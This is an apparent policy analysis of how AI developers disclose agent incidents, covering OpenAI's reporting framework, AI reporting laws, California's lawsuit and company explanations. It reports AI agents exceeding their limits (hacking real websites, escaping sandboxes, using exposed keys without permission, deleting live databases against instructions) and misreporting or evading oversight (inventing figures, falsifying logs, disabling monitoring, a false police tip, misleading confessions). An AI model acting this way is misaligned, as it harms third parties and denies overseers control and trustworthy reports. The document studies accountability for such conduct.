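OpenAI generally withholds the names of the organisations it notifies and lets them decide whether and when to go public. The policy researcher Mackenzie Arnold, cited by Mowshowitz in *What Also Happened*, objects that other incident-reporting systems give the affected party 90 days at most, partly because a company could bribe or threaten its victim to keep quiet.

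No one has produced evidence that OpenAI did this. Victims also have decent reasons for wanting some control over publicity, since news of an unrepaired flaw could attract other attackers. But voters and customers have an interest in how the developer behaved, whatever the victim prefers. And Services Australia could not make a considered choice about publicity until someone had read and understood the email.

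OpenAI tries to satisfy both sides by publishing anonymous summaries of the kinds of activity it finds, such as the use of exposed credentials. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI gave a timeline of its disclosures but not of the incidents. Without those dates, nobody can check how long OpenAI waited before telling each victim. It could publish the four dates for each case without naming anyone, which would reveal little that a victim needs to hide.

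### The disclosure framework

OpenAI confirmed the wiki case on 5 September and promised that within weeks it would publish a framework for disclosing misalignment. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, together with six reports.

Any employee can now flag a possible case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

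| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, including cases that may require notifying third parties | None |

OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework therefore sets deadlines for small cases but none for the kind that matters most to outsiders. A full investigation can take months, so OpenAI has good reason not to promise a finished report by a fixed date. It could still have set a deadline for a short first statement, since it published one within a day in July.

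The six reports also show how slow the old system was. The earliest case dated from October 2025, when a model that could not find a source for its answer uploaded a file to the internet in order to cite it. In another case, a model looking for earnings figures used exposed access keys without permission, then invented the figures when it still could not get them. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

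None of the six reports covered the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. The omission fits OpenAI's policy of deferring to victims, but it means the reports disclosed an invented earnings figure and not a break-in at a government agency.

The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI's staff decide which incidents qualify. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. Before the framework existed, OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after other people reported them. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* gives the example of an intrusion into RubyGems, which distributes software packages to programmers. One measure of the framework's success will be whether OpenAI publishes such cases before outsiders find them.

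### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic was the first to report its own July incidents, six days after discovering them. It has not named the three organisations involved. Its record since then is harder to assess. It did not find a January incident until August. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) summarises further disclosures that Anthropic made on 9 October. One agent had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, another had submitted a federal form after being told not to, and a third had used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying.

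The false tip shows why a developer should not wait to understand an incident before telling anyone. The police needed to know immediately that the tip was false, because they might otherwise have investigated an innocent person, but the explanation of why the agent had sent it could wait.

Telling people they were not affected can also be useful. At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that a review of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no similar breaches of Australian government websites.

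One company's disclosure can lead others to find their own incidents. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. On 29 July, Irregular, the firm that had supplied Anthropic's exercises, told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website during a test. The test's imaginary target happened to share its name with a real domain. OpenAI (2026) published the case on 4 August, along with the UK AI Security Institute's incident, which the institute had reported to OpenAI the day before. Irregular may well have looked for OpenAI's case because of Anthropic's. If OpenAI had waited until its technical report in late August to announce its role, these discoveries would probably have come later too.

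Less is public about Meta and Google. Conger and colleagues include both among the companies whose agents have hacked or tried to breach other organisations, and report that in every case the developer found out only afterwards. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, disclosed incidents months after they happened, as Anthropic did.

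The best-known Meta case became public in March 2026, when The Information reported that an AI agent had posted technical advice on an internal forum without its user's approval. An employee followed the advice, which exposed company and user data to unauthorised engineers for about two hours. Meta confirmed the incident and said nobody had mishandled user data. The photographer who lost the contents of a hard drive to Google's Antigravity publicised that incident. Customers like the photographer at least know at once that something has gone wrong, whereas Services Australia did not.

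### Cruise's incomplete account

Cruise, the self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors, spoke to regulators within a day of a serious crash but still made its position much worse. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

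Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published its report in January 2024. The firm found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators and city officials on 3 October, but nobody raised it in those meetings. Cruise's staff had decided to play the video and rely on it to show the dragging, but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting the impression that their car had caused the accident, so the company talked about the other driver.

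Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. Cruise had also omitted the dragging from written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which imposed a $1.5 million penalty. The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a further $500,000.

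These penalties totalled about $2.1 million and were all for what Cruise had reported, not for the crash. They were small compared with its other losses. On 24 October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

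It is hard to know how much of this the incomplete account caused. The department said it suspended the permits because the cars were unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise might have lost its permits for a while even if it had been candid, and General Motors later cited the cost of the business and growing competition. But another driver had caused the first collision, and Cruise could correct the dangerous manoeuvre with a software update. If Cruise had been candid, it would probably have faced a recall and a few bad months, but it would not have faced a criminal case over a false report.

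### How much to know before telling anyone

Cruise quickly gave a partial account that left out something it already knew. Kwon's advice to inform people "even with partial information" does not justify that omission. OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face, by contrast, was incomplete mainly because the investigation was unfinished. In an early notice, a company should therefore make clear what it does not yet know and whether it is withholding anything.

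Waiting for verified facts has advantages. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave early explanations of their models' behaviour that later proved wrong. A false alarm can waste days of the recipient's time. Axios reported in late September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of possible incidents between them. If that is right, sending a notice about every one would be unhelpful.

These arguments justify delaying an explanation more than they justify delaying a warning. Both companies were wrong about their models' motives, but a victim doesn't need to know the motive to cancel passwords, save logs before they expire and repair the flaw. In mid-August OpenAI knew of activity that had exposed a way into Services Australia's system. The agency went nearly four more weeks without a warning that somebody else might use the same route.

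In ordinary hacking cases, a common reason to delay disclosure is to keep the intruder from realising that investigators are watching. This reason mostly does not apply when the intruder is the developer's own agent, because the developer can turn it off.

The company should probably send a private warning within a day or two of the first solid evidence, even if it cannot yet explain what happened. The warning should go to a named person on the affected organisation's security team, by telephone if the case is serious. If the company cannot find the right person at a government agency, it can contact the national cyber security centre, which is where the Australian email ended up.

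Companies can wait somewhat longer to tell the public, because mistakes are harder to correct once published and publicising an unrepaired flaw may put other people at risk. A limit of 90 days, with extensions only for a flaw that is still dangerous, would give most victims time to make repairs. But 90 days from discovery would have been far too long in the wiki case, because OpenAI could have stayed silent until 19 September even though it had no flaw to keep secret.

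## What the law requires to be reported, and what follows

A company whose AI agents break into someone else's systems has few legal duties to report it. Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules for other events, such as criminals stealing customer records or a model contributing to dozens of deaths.

### The main reporting laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, comes closest to covering unauthorised actions. It requires "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act built on California's law, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

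The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign, sets specific deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

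The other laws are not specifically about AI. Since 2023 the SEC has required publicly traded companies to disclose important cyber incidents. Data-breach laws, such as California's and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), require organisations to report unauthorised access to personal data.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
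| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Certain deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, or a model deceiving its developer in a dangerous way | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if the risk is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Broadly similar to SB 53 | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
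| EU AI Act and its code | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
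| SEC rule | Publicly traded companies | A material cyber incident affecting the company's own systems | 4 business days after the company decides it is material | The public, through an SEC filing | Varies by case |
| California breach law | Businesses holding residents' personal data | An unauthorised person acquires unencrypted personal data | 30 days from discovery | Affected residents, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | Damages to affected customers |
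| GDPR | Organisations that control personal data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | Up to 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher |

### One break-in under each law

Suppose a developer is testing a model before release, and its agents get into another company's internal files, but they take no personal data and nobody gets hurt. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was fairly close to this. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed there was five datasets that appeared to be linked to hacking tests.

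SB 53 would probably not require a company to report a quiet break-in. The law covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a loss of control, only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but a quiet break-in would fall far below the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

The law requires developers to report one kind of incident even if nobody is injured: a model using deception to get around the developer's own controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The requirement does not apply to evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. If the agents in the example had falsified their logs, the developer would have to think harder about whether to report.

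SB 53 can apply to a model that is still being tested before release. The law covers a model once it has been trained with enough computing power, and the state's reporting form must ask whether the incident involved internal use. The law's exception for evaluations applies only to deception, and only when the developer designed the evaluation to elicit it. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation, which makes the exception sound broader than it is.

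The result would probably be the same under New York's law once it takes effect. The version the state legislature first passed, in June 2025, was broader and covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

European law is less clear. Reading another company's files does not obviously cause serious harm to property or any of the other harms in the AI Act's definition. But the code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches also covers cyberattacks, so its drafters presumably expected companies to report some of them. However, a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's definition, so a developer could argue that the deadline applies only to incidents that already meet that definition.

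The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer would argue that it meant the test to be isolated. The European Commission could reply that the conditions became real when the agents entered a real company's systems, and that the duties for the most capable models apply throughout a model's life. OpenAI would have trouble applying the exclusion to everything that happened in July, because one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was already on the market.

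The SEC's rule did not apply to OpenAI in July because its shares were not publicly traded. Even a listed developer might not have to report the example, since the rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data. The real July incident included an attack on OpenAI's research cluster, so if OpenAI had been listed, it would have had to decide whether investors would consider the incident important. The four-day deadline starts only after the company makes that decision, which it may not unreasonably delay.

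Data-breach law would not apply either, because the agents took no personal data. If they had taken some, the duty to report would normally fall on the organisation that held the data, such as a hospital, rather than on the developer whose agents took it. The developer may be the only one who knows about the theft, but these laws generally do not require it to tell the organisation, so the theft could go unreported.

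So the developer in this example could probably have stayed silent without breaking any of the American laws in the table. OpenAI went beyond what those laws clearly required when it contacted Hugging Face on the day it made the connection.

### Did OpenAI file a report?

At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

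Snow was probably right, but some of the most relevant evidence came out afterwards. In late August, METR reported that some agents had falsified their logs. This looks like deception aimed at monitoring, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than lying. But the forgeries were small and crude, so it would be hard to show that they materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

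A later discovery may fit the law better. According to the Associated Press, California notes in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the company reported in early October that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. OpenAI would still have had to judge whether the behaviour was deceptive and how much it increased the risk of catastrophe, because SB 53 initially leaves both judgements to the developer.

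There is no public record of whether OpenAI reported any of these incidents, though it may have done so voluntarily. Developers and members of the public submit reports through a confidential portal, described on the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests. Starting in 2027, Cal OES must send the governor and legislature an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information, which might show whether anyone filed a report but probably not who did.

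Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. A lack of reports would not show whether companies are complying, since there may have been no incidents serious enough to require one.

Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. A good summary from OpenAI could have warned the state about the company's research agents before July. These summaries are confidential too, and their quality is limited by how well the developer understands the risk.

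### Attempts to lower the threshold

Late changes to SB 53 limited some kinds of reportable incident to those causing actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, had earlier proposed a tougher one, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

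SB 1047 would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including incidents in which a model acted without a user's request. A developer could still have argued that a model stealing a few files did not increase the risk enough to require a report.

Newsom has since moved towards Wiener's position. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He asked how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable and how to require outside safety evaluators. He also asked about requiring an emergency "kill switch", which was part of the bill he vetoed.

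OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants SB 53 strengthened. In August it called for the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had already decided to expand this monitoring, so the requirement would add relatively little to its burden and would make its competitors do the same. The requirement would still be useful, because developers can only report incidents they detect.

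A lower threshold could produce more reports than the state can read, since most of the possible incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic have been reviewing are presumably trivial. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, treats how to sort incident information as one of California's main choices in carrying out the law, and urges the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. One workable rule would be to require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to somebody else's non-public systems, whatever the damage. That would cover the incidents involving Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare service but leave out most cases where a model sends spam or disobeys instructions.

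Congress could replace the state rules with the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would create a national version of the California and New York laws, including incident reporting, and permanently override the states. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that only one official in the Commerce Department could enforce it, so it would go unenforced if that official were not interested. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would instead create a voluntary reporting system. That would at least give companies a place to report incidents below the legal thresholds, but the companies with the worst incidents would have the least reason to use it.

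### California's lawsuit

A company can be sued over an incident that it was not required to report. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation and then served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group.

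The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws rather than SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California says OpenAI misled its customers and the public by claiming to test its models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing, broke its own policies, and continued despite evidence that its sandboxes could not contain the models.

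The state also alleges a public nuisance, which in California means something harmful that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains the argument that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. California has used nuisance law against a widespread hazard before. In 2019, three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a long-running case over lead paint in homes.

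The first claim looks stronger. A court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did, and OpenAI has admitted it was not running its reasoning monitors on the July tests. The nuisance claim depends much more on possible future harms, such as attacks on hospitals or power grids. Lead paint was already in people's homes, whereas the harm from OpenAI's agents has so far been modest.

None of these allegations has been tested in court, and at least one seems to conflict with other evidence. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's August report, its own alert on 19 July led to the discovery, and its staff then contacted Hugging Face. The state's broader allegation that OpenAI noticed far too late does not depend on who contacted whom.

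### The 80 losses of control

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. IBTimes UK reported that the company had made only 27 such incidents public by the time of the lawsuit.

An agent that escaped its sandbox and looked up a web page might count as a loss of control, so the figure of 80 does not mean that OpenAI's agents carried out 80 successful attacks. The state says it has been unable to get details of the full set, which makes the number hard to interpret. If the other 50 or so were trivial, OpenAI could probably help itself by describing them.

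California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so.

In one of the later incidents, on 20 September, after OpenAI had announced its security improvements, an agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during a training run and accessed an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. Perhaps OpenAI did not class the alert as severe enough for its 30-minute rule, but if it did, the rule failed within a month of being announced.

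OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge common to every major AI lab, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This is a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but it does little to answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own testing. It could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, though normal precautions can still be careless.

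### What California could win

California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company that was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its own records.

But a court could count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If a court counted each misleading statement to each customer separately, OpenAI's penalties could become very large, though the state would first have to prove the statements were misleading.

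California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the lawsuit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI says it has already begun this work. A court order could still matter more than the money, because the company could no longer relax these controls whenever they became inconvenient.

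SB 53 could have supported a different kind of case, because it lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework or makes a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Neither violation requires anyone to have been injured. However, both provisions cover only catastrophic risk, and misleading statements are exempt if they were reasonable and made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law lets California challenge a much wider range of safety claims.

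### The federal and European inquiries

Like Bonta, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating. It confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

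The FTC is relying on its power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it will presumably compare the companies' safety promises with their conduct, much as California is doing. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind, but it can seek an order, which often lasts 20 years, and ask for penalties if the company breaks it.

The European Commission can fine AI companies directly. According to *At NCSL, Geoffrey Hinton Warns State Lawmakers* (Hendrix, 2026), it gained full enforcement powers over them on 2 August 2026. That was about three weeks after the agents got into Hugging Face, but the reporting duty had already applied for a year. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

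The exclusion for testing before release is likely to be a major issue. Some lawyers argue that it puts the companies' tests beyond the Act's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Act would cover a model that misbehaves in a customer's office but not a more dangerous prototype that hacks into the same office from a laboratory. That would be strange, but judges may decide that only legislators can fix it.

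### When disclosures become evidence

California built much of its case against OpenAI from material the company chose to publish. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that the lawsuit draws on the company's disclosures and cites incidents that OpenAI had started reporting voluntarily. According to the Associated Press, the complaint also cites a November report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

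A cautious lawyer at another AI company could conclude from this that the company is legally safer saying nothing, provided nobody finds out. Publishing an account of an incident gives regulators and anyone who might sue a dated admission of what went wrong. Publishing research on a danger makes it harder to argue later that the danger was unforeseeable.

Under California's rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a company's repairs after an incident to prove that it was negligent beforehand. Otherwise companies might leave hazards in place to avoid looking guilty. The rule doesn't generally cover a company's report on why the incident happened. OpenAI can therefore add monitors without conceding negligence in court, but its published statement that early signals "should have" triggered a faster response could be used against it.

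Still, the lawsuit does not show that silence would have been safer. California also relies on the gap between the 27 incidents OpenAI made public and the 80 it admitted privately, and it treats OpenAI's reluctance to share details as part of the problem. OpenAI would have looked worse if investigators had discovered the whole Hugging Face attack themselves. And if the company's earlier promises about testing were misleading, as California alleges, those promises created the legal risk that the later disclosures helped to expose.

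A company probably takes the greatest risk when it discloses an incident that nobody else is likely to find. OpenAI had little chance of hiding its role at Hugging Face, but it could probably have kept quiet about agents disabling its internal monitoring. Reports of incidents like the second are especially useful to other developers, who may have the same problem without knowing it.

A different liability rule could weaken the incentive to hide mistakes. Keith Porcaro of Duke Law, whose argument Hendrix summarises, would treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, where a company pays for the damage it causes however careful it was. Admitting carelessness would then cost a company less, because it would owe compensation anyway. The company would still have a reason to hide the incident itself, so the rule would encourage honest explanations more than early reports.

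### Protected reporting in aviation

Aviation has faced a similar problem. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly avoided the same terrain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. If somebody reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will normally not fine them or suspend their licence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, or people the FAA has found in violation of its rules in the previous five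 years.

An AI equivalent could have been useful in May 2026. An engineer who saw agents leaving notes on a package server could have reported this to a neutral body without accusing anyone or going to the press. The body could then have asked other companies whether they had seen the same thing.

The NASA system, however, protects individuals, whereas California is suing a company. The FAA has a separate programme for companies. An airline that discloses a violation can avoid a fine if the violation was inadvertent and the airline reports it promptly and before the FAA learns of it, stops it at once, and agrees to a lasting fix.

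Neither programme replaces compulsory reporting. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of any accident, and the board then investigates. US law keeps the board's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue using other evidence. SB 53 gives developers much less protection. It keeps their incident reports from the public, but nothing in it prevents the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it.

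Critics of protected reporting worry that it can shelter negligence, and a case from aviation supports them. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had made nearly 60,000 flights with 46 planes that had missed required inspections for cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted this as a voluntary disclosure even though Southwest kept flying the planes for days afterwards. Two FAA inspectors eventually took the matter to Congress, and in 2009 Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million.

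The conditions for protection were sensible, but the supervisor did not enforce them. An AI regulator could make the same mistake, especially if it depended on a few large companies for most of its information. Protection could also be unfair to victims if it prevented them from recovering their losses. It would be better to protect companies only from fines and leave victims free to sue using the underlying logs.

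OpenAI would have had mixed results under the conditions applied to airlines. It contacted Hugging Face promptly, but it had restarted its tests on 7 July after a repair that failed within a day, so a regulator might doubt that it had stopped the problem at once. A regulator would find it much easier to refuse the Medicare case, because OpenAI waited nearly four weeks to tell Services Australia about the breach.

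## How companies explain what happened

California is using OpenAI's own descriptions of its testing against it in court, so companies have good reason to choose their words carefully after an incident. But a company usually has to explain the cause before anyone has finished investigating. It can blame an employee, its own controls, a supplier, the novelty of the technology, or the AI system.

| Where the explanation puts the cause | Case | The company's explanation | What else came out |
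|---|---|---|---|
| An employee | Meta, March 2026 | An engineer should have checked an agent's advice | The agent had posted the advice without approval |
| An employee | Amazon, early 2026 | "User error", not AI | A briefing note on later outages listed missing safeguards for AI tools |
| Its own controls | Replit, July 2025 | The deletion "should never be possible" | The customer could recover the data, though the agent had told him otherwise |
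| A supplier | PocketOS, April 2026 | A coding tool and a cloud host had failed | The host recovered the data and admitted a gap in its safeguards |
| Novelty | OpenAI, July 2026 | The attack was "unprecedented" | Staff had seen agents reach the internet in May |
| The machine | Air Canada, 2024 | The airline was not liable for what its chatbot wrote | An employee had already admitted that the chatbot was misleading |

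### Blaming an engineer

In the Meta case, an in-house agent posted an answer to a technical question on a company forum without approval. An engineer followed the answer and exposed sensitive data as a result. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", according to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*. Clayton said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks". A disclaimer had also stated that the answer came from a bot.

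The agent did not change anyone's access to data, but posting the answer was itself unauthorised, as The Information had reported from Meta's internal communications. Clayton did not explain why the agent could post without approval, or why one employee's mistake could expose so much. Particle's *Meta Confirms ‘Sev 1’ Incident*, a news aggregator's summary, says Meta's internal report cited other contributing issues. If so, the engineer's failure to check was only part of the cause.

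Amazon gave a similar explanation for a failure involving Kiro, its AI coding agent. In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending went down in one region. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's sources said engineers had let Kiro make changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

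Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It had also told the Financial Times it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". Gizmodo answered that a person could have made the same error, but that an AI agent had made this one. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

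If engineers gave an agent too much access and it deleted something important, both the access and the agent's choice contributed, so these accounts conflict less than they seem to. "Coincidence" is the hardest part of Amazon's account to defend, because excessive access does no damage until someone or something uses it, and an engineer might well have hesitated before deleting a whole environment.

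Amazon also had a commercial reason to defend Kiro, because it sells the tool. The company's leaders had set an internal goal of 80% weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

The Financial Times reported a second incident, and in a post Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The denial may have been accurate, but someone who read only the post could easily have concluded there was no second incident.

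More evidence emerged in March, after several severe outages on Amazon's shopping site. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note describing a "trend of incidents" over recent months, involving "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. The note listed new uses of AI, with safeguards "not yet fully established", as a contributing factor. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon publicly said that only one incident had directly involved AI tools, and blamed an engineer who had acted on inaccurate advice. Even so, it told staff that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes. Fortune (2026) reports that senior executive Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

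The March outages may not have involved any unauthorised action, since an AI tool can produce bad advice without exceeding its permissions. But within a single month, Meta and Amazon each blamed an engineer for trusting an AI tool's advice. Companies that push staff to use these tools should expect some employees to trust them too much.

### Replit's apology

Replit, which sells an AI agent that builds software, blamed its own product. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent when it deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and after Lemkin had told it not to proceed without human approval.

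Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He said little about the agent's disobedience. Replit began separating development databases from those used by live products, and started work on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything (Fortune, 2025). Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem (NDTV, 2025).

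Replit deserves credit for this, although it had fewer people to blame than Meta or Amazon did. The user was a paying customer who had given clear instructions, and blaming the agent would have meant blaming Replit, which had built it.

The agent's own explanation was much less reliable. When Lemkin questioned it, it wrote that it had panicked and "destroyed months of work in seconds". It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he then did. A language model can produce a fluent confession without a reliable record of why it acted. Lemkin said afterwards that he should have challenged what it told him, much as Anthropic's staff later regretted relying on what Claude said about its own beliefs.

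### PocketOS and its suppliers

The PocketOS case involved four companies. PocketOS, a small firm that makes booking software for car rental businesses, used the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and stored its data with the cloud host Railway. On 24 April 2026, the Cursor agent ran into a login problem while working in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database in nine seconds.

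In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane blamed Cursor, which had advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and Railway, which had carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. He put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility. He wrote that PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and would never have stored it if it had known the token could delete live data.

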